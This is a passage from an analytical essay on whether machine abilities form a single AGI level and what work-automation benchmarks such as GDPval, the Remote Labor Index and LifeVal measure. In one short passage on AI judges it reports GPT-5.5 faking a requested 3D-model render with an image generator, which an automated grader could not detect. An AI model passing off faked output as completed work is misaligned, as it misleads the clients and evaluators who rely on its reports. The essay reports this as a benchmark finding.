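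Majumdar's final argument is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. Under this theorem, no program can always determine from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. He concludes that an AI could not certify its own generality, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates are ill-posed.

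Rice's theorem probably does not apply here, because it covers programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have limited time. With a finite list of tasks, time limits and automatic scoring, an examiner could in principle run the agent on every task and add up the scores. Even where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible agent.

### Many narrow systems

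Even if no single system could do all useful work, a large collection of specialists might. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to win because resources are limited and training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them. Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. They doubt that an AI built to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match AlphaFold on proteins, unless that AI developed specialised parts internally. This exception is a large concession, because a customer who could give any kind of work to one product with thousands of specialised parts would reasonably call it general.

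A collection of separate programs would meet the full-automation target if it included a program capable of each task on the list, because the target concerns what machines can do, not how they do it. Legg and Hutter take the same view of intelligence and would accept even an impossibly large table of stored answers, as long as it performed well. Majumdar's stricter definition of AGI excludes a "bag of independent skills" by requiring that experience with some tasks improve performance on others. A collection of programs that never learn from each other's work could therefore automate every existing task without being AGI in his sense.

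In practice, some part of the collection would need broad abilities. A hospital planning a new ward needs legal, medical, financial and architectural work, and each specialist has to know what the others have decided. People are paid to organise such projects, so this coordination is one of the useful tasks. The 18,796 task statements in O\*NET form about 177 million pairs, and many projects combine far more than two tasks. Engineers could not write a program for every combination in advance, so the coordinating program would have to handle new ones.

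Someone also has to build the specialists. If human engineers build a new one for each new kind of work, people are still doing useful cognitive work, and the machines have not met the full-automation target. To meet it, the collection must also include machines that can design, train and test new specialists as well as engineers do. The collection could then learn new kinds of work, even if each program did only one thing. The full-automation target therefore seems to require a general ability to learn, though only as broad as what human engineers can already teach machines to do. The Charter definition doesn't require this, because engineers could go on building specialists by hand while machines did most of the other work.

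## Do machine abilities rise together enough to form a single level?

If some AI abilities lag years behind others, the date AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. If all abilities improved together by about the same amount, a machine that matched lawyers at checking contracts would match accountants and translators within a few months. It would also meet the Charter definition and the full-automation target at nearly the same time, so disagreements about task lists and human baselines would barely affect the date.

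### Looking for a common factor

Researchers have tried to find out which of these is closer to the truth by borrowing the statistics behind the g factor in psychology. They treat AI models as the people sitting the tests and benchmarks as the tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescale the columns so that each counts equally, and look for the weighted sum of columns that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share of the variation is:

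(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

With ten benchmarks, the first principal component explains 10% of the variance in models' scores if the scores are unrelated, 55% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if every benchmark ranks and spaces the models identically. For human mental tests, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

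A common factor accounts for a larger share of the variation among AI models. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested 591 language models on 12 tests and found that a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. In the same year Ruan and colleagues used a few principal components to predict how models would do on other tasks, including tasks that involve using software tools. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the common factor's share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

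In the most careful of these studies, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before he analysed the data. He used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and kept the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores, and those four benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule he had chosen.

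Other studies have found more than one factor. In data on 29 models and 27 tasks, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the three were correlated and that comprehension rose strongly with model size. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count, as well as on the data.

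### Old models and new models

Newer AI models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so part of the common factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer removed this trend by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing what was left. The common factor's share of the variation in scores fell from 90% to 77%. In a similar exercise, Zhu looked only at the variation that benchmarks share, and the first factor's part of it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though that fall is within the margin of error.

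The trend matters more here than it does to a psychologist, who would treat it as a nuisance. Our question is whether abilities improve over the same years, and a shared trend is one way they can do so. Zhu himself says that the part he removed contains real progress.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm anything. He also subtracted the common factor and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. This average is weak evidence, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, what remains of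 each model's five scores has to add up to about zero, and the average would be roughly −0.25 in any case. The individual correlations are more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics, given their overall strength, were also unusually good at graduate-level science, and models that were unusually good at graduate-level science tended to be weaker than expected at school arithmetic.

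### Why one factor dominates

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce the same pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

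Epoch AI's own analysis, in which the first component captured about half the variation, gives a little support to the second explanation. A smaller component, which was only borderline significant, separated out models that were good at acting through software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on it, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence, though this is also compatible with skills carrying over from one industry to another.

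The difference matters a great deal for the full-automation target. In the deep world, machines would take over work that only a few hundred people do at about the same time as common work of similar difficulty. In the contingent world, they would take it over only once somebody thought that worth paying for, which might never happen. This would be less of a problem for the Charter definition, because machines would still get better at common, well-paid work across the board for as long as the money lasted.

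The choice of benchmarks may also make the common factor look bigger than it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu left out the only benchmark in his set that used images because too few models had scores on it. No leaderboard tests whether a model can chair a tense meeting. Krakauer adds that companies know the benchmarks in advance and train for them, which people taking an intelligence test mostly can't do.

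### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI nonetheless uses the common factor to build an index that puts models on a single scale. Its researchers found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, and Epoch AI cites this agreement as its reason for building the index. The index can also compare models released years apart that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks used. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

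The statistical model, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles the ones that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all three from the scores alone. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Scores can rise at quite different rates on two benchmarks of the same difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 points on this scale to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark called WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so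 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

We can't use the index to test whether there is one capability, because that assumption is built into its formula. No score on it means "human-level" either. Many people with no science degree do well on visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level physics, while many models have shown the reverse, so a single scale can't rank people and models correctly on both.

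To test how much a single number leaves out, Zhu hid one of twelve work benchmarks at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods. An average is therefore a good guide to which models are better at work-like tests, but its typical error was almost half a standard deviation, which is large for judging whether a particular model passes a particular standard.

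### Rising together without arriving together

All these results have a bigger problem as evidence that AGI is one level. Correlations describe whether scores move together, not how high they are. The table gives invented scores for three successive models.

| Model | Checking contracts | Running a month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 5 |
| Second | 70 | 10 |
| Third | 90 | 15 |

The correlation between the two tasks is exactly 1, so one factor explains all the variation in scores. Yet if professionals score 80 on both tasks, the third model already beats them at contracts, while at 5 points per model it will take another 13 models to match them at projects. Factor studies discard these differences in level at the start, when researchers rescale every benchmark to the same average. So even if a common factor explains 90% of the variation, a machine can still be far above people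 at some tasks and far below them at others.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and real systems have a lot of it. OpenAI's recent models have begun to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but none of the six models that Hong tried on her employer's ordinary work met its standard for staff. In early 2026, Todd judged in *Do we already have AGI?* that models were worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at managing a vending machine while someone tried to scam them, although they could recall more languages than any person and complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours. Some of these gaps have probably narrowed since, as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish a week's work. But if one gap closes two years after another,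 a definition that requires closing both will be met two years later than one that requires closing only the first.

Machine abilities seem to rise together, in that better models tend to be better at most things. But nobody has shown that these abilities reach human standards together, and the examples suggest that they don't.

### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's 2023 scale rates performance separately from breadth to try to account for jaggedness. According to Todd, a "competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and one at the top level outperforms everyone. He reports that even the paper's 2025 update placed existing systems at "emerging", below competent.

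Separating the two dimensions helps describe a jagged system, but giving it a single level still requires choosing the share of tasks on which it must reach that level. Suppose a machine is expert at 60% of tasks, at least competent at 85%, and at least emerging at all of them. It is an expert AGI if the rule requires half the tasks, a competent AGI if it requires 80%, and only an emerging AGI if it requires all of them.

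*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems in ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points, and 100 points is AGI. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate.

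| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained 7 points in reasoning and none in memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. An employee with these scores would forget each day's instructions by the next morning. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a later model, to do better on memory with suitable software around it, but he doubted that it would reach 100% and thought even a full score might not be enough for AGI.

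As with the full-automation target, changing the weights would not affect a full score, but it would affect lower ones. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and a score of 57 does not imply that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI in time, effort or usefulness.

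"A Definition of AGI" says that it measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that its score does not directly predict automation. A well-educated adult can't audit a bank without years of training, so a machine that scores 100 points by matching such an adult might not be able to either. A machine with a much lower score could do a great deal of paid work, if the work needed only the abilities it had.

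### The rule for combining scores

Two machines can have the same average score but very different uses. If the human level is 100 in each of ten domains, a machine that scores 100 in eight and 0 in the other two averages 80, as does a machine that scores 80 in all ten.

| Rule | Eight at 100, two at 0 | Ten at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 80 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) | 0 | 80 |
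| Lowest score | 0 | 80 |
| Share of domains at human level | 80% | 0% |

The two machines tie on the usual average, but the second scores far higher on the geometric mean, and the first has far more domains at human level. Counting domains this way is close to how Nilsson proposed to count jobs. GPT-5 scores 57 on the average, 0 on the geometric mean and 20% on the count.

The geometric mean is a poor way to measure progress because one nearly worthless improvement can change it greatly. If GPT-5 had got 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0 to about 39. The geometric mean does, however, rightly reflect that strengths elsewhere can't make up for some weaknesses.

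The elasticity of substitution, σ, used earlier to describe how easily buyers can replace one task with another, offers a less arbitrary way to choose how to combine the scores. The arithmetic mean treats abilities as perfect substitutes, so extra ability in mathematics fully compensates for missing memory. The geometric mean corresponds to a σ of 1, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a σ of 0. A machine with eight domains at 100 and two at 50 would score 90 by the arithmetic mean, 87 by the geometric mean, 78 if σ were 0.3 and 50 by its lowest score. The right σ depends on the work. A firm that can send a machine only the tasks that suit it cares about the machine's strengths, while someone who wants to hand over a whole job needs a measure closer to the lowest score. No single number therefore suits every kind of automation, even when everyone agrees on the machine's score in each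 domain.

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that needs no list of abilities. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said it was, "alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for thresholds that developers would cross only with adequate safeguards.

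For a text of *T* tokens, with *p* as the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, the logarithm of perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base-2 logarithms, these count as 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, meaning the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total of 6 bits is also the least space in which anyone with that model could store the text without loss. Better prediction therefore means better compression, and Pachocki thinks the surprising new abilities of AI models come mainly from progress on compression.

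OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own company code, held out of their training. Hindustan Times gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity jumped once log-perplexity fell below 0.80, and models began to settle open mathematical problems at around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the models' uncertainty in predicting the code fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

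With such a scale, nobody has to choose and weight the domains, and developers can measure a model before they know what it can do. Models also don't reach the top of it as quickly as they do on an exam. But log-perplexity misses much of what makes models useful. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Over much of the same period, the ten-domain score more than doubled, from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. The two scales could hardly show such different amounts of progress if they both measured a single level of ability.

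Pachocki acknowledges this gap in the list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. He says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He adds that nobody knows how low perplexity could go, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and that near the lowest possible value a small improvement may represent a large gain in intelligence.

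*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower perplexity doesn't even guarantee more right answers. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 51% every time, so it always picks correctly, but its perplexity is 1.96, close to the 2 of a coin toss. The second gives the right option 99% on nine questions in ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, yet its perplexity is only about 1.11.

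Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft avoided these problems by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens. According to Zvi, it scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief suggested counting bits per byte of text, which would remove the dependence on tokens but still require a shared set of test documents.

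The comparison with IQ is partly misleading, because an IQ score places a person among other people, with 100 as the average by construction, whereas no value of log-perplexity marks the ability of an average adult or a competent accountant. Someone could try to find such a value by giving models at each score a sample of real jobs. The results would apply only to models with the same later training and surrounding software, since both affect what a model can do without changing its base perplexity. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, they would limit how well their base models predict a sample of text, but the amount of paid work those models could do might keep growing for years.

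## What do tests of automated work measure?

The most direct way to measure how much paid work a model can do is to give it some and judge the result, as several tests built since 2025 do. Each uses a sample of tasks to represent useful work in general and needs a standard of good work and a pass mark. AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and results on tests of work vary widely. In autumn 2025, the best model on one test matched professionals nearly half the time, while the best on another completed one project in 40.

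### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work from large parts of the US economy. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's O\*NET tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

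Under the 60% rule, the job list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes some that few people would call desk work, such as registered nurses, concierges and supervisors of police officers. But GDPval tests only the parts of these jobs that produce a file, such as a nursing care plan. A model could do well on the nursing tasks and still be unable to do most of what a nurse does in a shift.

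Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220, five for each occupation, so concierges count as much as lawyers. OpenAI used pay to choose the occupations, but the score is a count of tasks, not a share of hours or pay.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade each GDPval task by comparing the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. They could sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. When GDPval launched, they rated 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the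 human expert's. AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* reports a much higher score for a later OpenAI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives results for the company's September 2026 flagship, doesn't include a GDPval score.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that was only as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If judges called a fifth of all pairs a tie, two equally good accountants would each score 60% against the other (20% plus half of the remaining 80%). A score of 83% is probably well above parity. But it doesn't mean that the model can do 83% of the work in these occupations, or that its failures are harmless. All the models that Patwardhan and colleagues examined sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

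The score also depends partly on how the work looks. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the squares by telling the model to check its work carefully, and the new instructions led judges to prefer its work five percentage points more often.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses a different sample of useful work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly through Upwork. The 240 projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, video games and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charged an average of $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less.

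Three evaluators judge each project as a whole and decide by majority whether the AI's version meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

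The best AI agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successful projects were cheaper than average, so it earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues present as a sign of high reliability. But agreement is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails, since two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The low automation rate is still believable, because many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and the failures also included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

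By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

Better models explain only part of this rise, because the conditions also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an earlier spending limit of $30 per project. In the new round the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours and could use more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic sent work back for revision. This seems a fair way to test what the models can do, since a firm would also use a good harness. However, $150 is close to the $200 that a typical project cost when a person did it, so some of the automated projects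 may have saved little money.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain why models scored lower on these projects than on GDPval's tasks, even though the projects take people about four times as long on average. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons, which rate a task by how long it takes people, therefore fit this kind of work poorly.

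The kind of work matters more. Much of GDPval consists of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects are largely design, video, sound and 3D models. The few projects that AI agents completed when the benchmark launched included report writing, collecting data from websites and simple interactive charts, along with some sound editing and logos. According to Mazeika and colleagues, many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking around a building or playing a game.

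The pass marks differ too. A flawed report can win on GDPval if the expert's report is worse, but a freelance project has to be good enough for a client to accept. Nobody has marked the same work by both rules, so how much of the gap comes from this difference is unknown.

To estimate what share of computer work AI can do, we need to know how much of that work resembles the tasks in each test. If 90% of it were like GDPval and 10% like the freelance projects, the weighted average of the best launch scores would be about 43%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 7%. Neither test measures those proportions, so the scores can't show whether a system does "most" of the work, as the Charter definition requires.

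### Tests that a computer can mark

Expert judges are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with AI. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it passed about as many older models' projects as people did, then used it on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a bathroom from its 3D model, but it faked the picture with an image generator. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still bad at using.

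A safer way to automate marking is to choose tasks whose results an ordinary program can check. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) does this for office administration, using patterns of work from Zapier, a company that connects business software. A task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to find the right commands, follow company policies and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the correct data ended up in the correct places, so the test compares the agent's work with a correct result rather than with a particular person's performance.

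*AssetForge* (2026) reports that the public version has 600 tasks, divided equally among finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. An agent gets no credit for a partly completed task. The best models scored below 10% in April 2026, but by September OpenAI was reporting 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

A rise that fast could come from general improvement or from practice on similar work. *AssetForge* describes a way to generate practice tasks for business agents and reports a check that found none of them matched the test's public tasks. The more a model has practised one kind of work, the less we can infer from its score about how well it does other kinds.

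*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a test meant to cover almost all work done on computers. It groups O\*NET occupations into 55 fields, leaving out sectors whose main work isn't digital. More than 250 experts helped to build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks, and a program can mark most of them against the expert's own solution. Often the work gets no marks for quality unless it meets a basic condition, such as a cutting machine's path not causing a collision.

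Sun and colleagues report how many tasks an agent completes perfectly and its average score with partial credit. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

| Difficulty | Tasks completed perfectly | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tier | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Middle tier, spanning all 55 fields | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Hardest tier | 0% | 11.2 |

Across all three tiers, it completed 24% of tasks perfectly. In its September results, OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on the same test but doesn't state which measure it used. OpenAI also reports 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, which Sun and colleagues found completed only 22% of tasks perfectly, so OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit. The difference between partial credit and perfect completion matters to an employer because a set of accounts that earns 65 marks out of 100 might need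 ten minutes of correction, or an accountant might have to start again.

Choosing tasks that a program can mark also changes what kind of work is tested. Sun and colleagues rejected "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nobody could check the result objectively, and preferred a task in which the agent reproduces an existing game. An agent reproducing a game doesn't have to decide what would make it good, as a designer would. Tests marked by programs will therefore tend to leave out the deciding and evaluating that Narayanan expects to become a larger part of professional work.

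Sun and colleagues say that an agent that passes their exams would show that it is ready for sustained work in a profession. This claim is too strong for the public test. Its middle tier has 55 tasks for 55 fields, and success on about one task per field isn't enough to show that an agent is ready for sustained work in any of them.

### Useful tasks that nobody is paid for

All these tests start from paid work. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI introduced LifeVal, which instead covers everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing a budget and caring for a relative. It includes the kind of unpaid work done by the woman in the earlier example, who manages her father's medical appointments.

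HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI built the benchmark. OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked about 4,000 people what they wanted an AI assistant to help with. A group of about 100 users wrote the tasks and the marking schemes, and they had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. For example, someone who proposed a financial planning task needed several years' experience of working with a financial adviser. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

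Astra scored, for example, 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Such scores on single tasks suggest that the marking schemes give partial credit. If so, an overall score of 80% needn't mean that Astra finished four tasks in five. Thomas also warns, in *ChatGPT peut-il vraiment vous aider au quotidien ?*, that a letter ready to send doesn't prove that a government office has received it.

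OpenAI ran the test on its own models and had already been using it to improve them "over the past year", according to a company post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026). Part of the gain since GPT-5.2 may therefore come from training aimed at tasks like these.

LifeVal also can't show what share of unpaid work AI could take over, because OpenAI selected tasks that people wanted help with. One of them is arranging to watch a match remotely with a grandmother. The assistant can find a time and set up the call, but the grandmother presumably wants to watch the match with her grandchild. Time-use surveys could supply weights for the unpaid tasks that wage data leave out, but someone would still have to separate the hours people spend just to get a task done from those they spend because they want to take part.

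### From finished tasks to output

If a model completes more tasks, the people who use it won't necessarily produce more. OpenAI found that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but noted that these figures leave out the time people spend supervising the models and fixing their work.

GDPval's own numbers show how much that omission matters. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, the model attempts it in almost no time, and the expert spends one hour checking the result. If 47.6% of attempts are good enough and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, each task takes her 4.7 hours on average, so she works 1.5 times as fast, not 100 times. At a success rate of 83%, she would work about 3.2 times as fast, and even a perfect model would make her only seven times as fast if she still checked everything. The real gain could be larger if she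 can repair poor attempts instead of starting again, or smaller if checking takes longer without another expert's version for comparison.

In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had increased coding activity in actual software work by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. The gap could have several causes, each with different observable effects.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
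|---|---|
| The models aren't good enough | Developers discard or rewrite much of the extra code |
| Other tasks hold up the work | Good code waits for decisions, testing and approval |
| Firms are slow to adapt | Firms that reorganise release more software, even with the same models |

The time spent on other tasks could explain the whole gap. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of a software engineer's work before AI tools arrived. If that third became 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish about 27% more software, which is close to the 30% that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. If that third took no time at all, engineers would finish 50% more.

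The match may be a coincidence. The 180% is the top of a range, and more coding activity doesn't always mean faster work, since developers might produce more code because it has become easy to write, and some of that code could be bad. But the calculation shows that weak output growth is only weak evidence that the models are bad at coding, and better evidence that they can't yet do the whole job. The full-automation target also includes deciding what to build and checking that it works.

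Slow adoption, by contrast, would reduce output even if a machine could do everything. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, partly because firms had to change their procedures. Because data on adoption and growth therefore arrive late, they test models directly. Sun and colleagues observe that strong test results have had little effect on many professions, but they attribute this largely to poor tests. Better tests would help developers find out what models can't do, but they wouldn't make a hospital change its procedures any sooner.

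### What the tests leave out

Even for work done on a computer, the tests have large gaps. Sun and colleagues matched 16 earlier benchmarks to their list of 55 fields and found that 13 fields appeared in none of them. GDPval covered 16 fields and the Remote Labor Index covered 14. Their own benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, covers all 55, partly because they drew up the list.

The tests also leave out much of what happens within a job, so covering more fields would not fix everything. GDPval gives the model all the information it needs at the start, although finding out what a client wants is often a large part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communicating with other people, unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data or a company's own software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and project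 management because these require a client or a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

Researchers could test some of this by having a model work with colleagues. Simulated colleagues would be cheap, but they might be more patient and consistent than real people, who forget to reply or change their minds. A trial in a real workplace would be more convincing. Hong's test at Epoch AI was a step towards this because it used her employer's own tasks. In a fuller version, the model would have to arrange its own meetings, ask for missing information and deal with disagreements, while its colleagues judged it as they would a new employee. Like hiring, such a trial would be expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

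Responsibility over a long period is harder to test. Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours, and the Center for AI Safety allows a day. A finance manager may be responsible for a company's accounts for years, and a mistake in January can go unnoticed until an audit in December. A firm could let a model manage its accounts for a year, but by the end developers would probably have replaced the model several times. One successful year would also be weak evidence, because testers would need about 300 trial years without a serious failure to be 95% confident that such failures happen in fewer than one year in a hundred. They could complete those trials in a single year by running copies at 300 firms, if that many firms would take the risk. A simulated company could run much faster, but it would include only the problems its designers had thought of.

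No fixed test can include tasks that nobody has invented yet, but Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this may not matter. They argue that a calculator could not learn the new jobs that human calculators moved into, whereas an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general skills that let it do new jobs too. That condition matters because developers know which kinds of work the tests contain. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Sun and colleagues publish only about a tenth of their tasks. Keeping tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar work, such as ring design or spreadsheet tasks.

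The learning test suggested earlier would avoid this problem because it uses kinds of work that appeared after a model's training ended. If a model did almost as well on this work as on familiar work, Mazeika and colleagues would probably be right about new jobs. If its score fell sharply, people would still have to prepare models for each new kind of work.

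## What happened when forecasts, contracts and public claims depended on the term?

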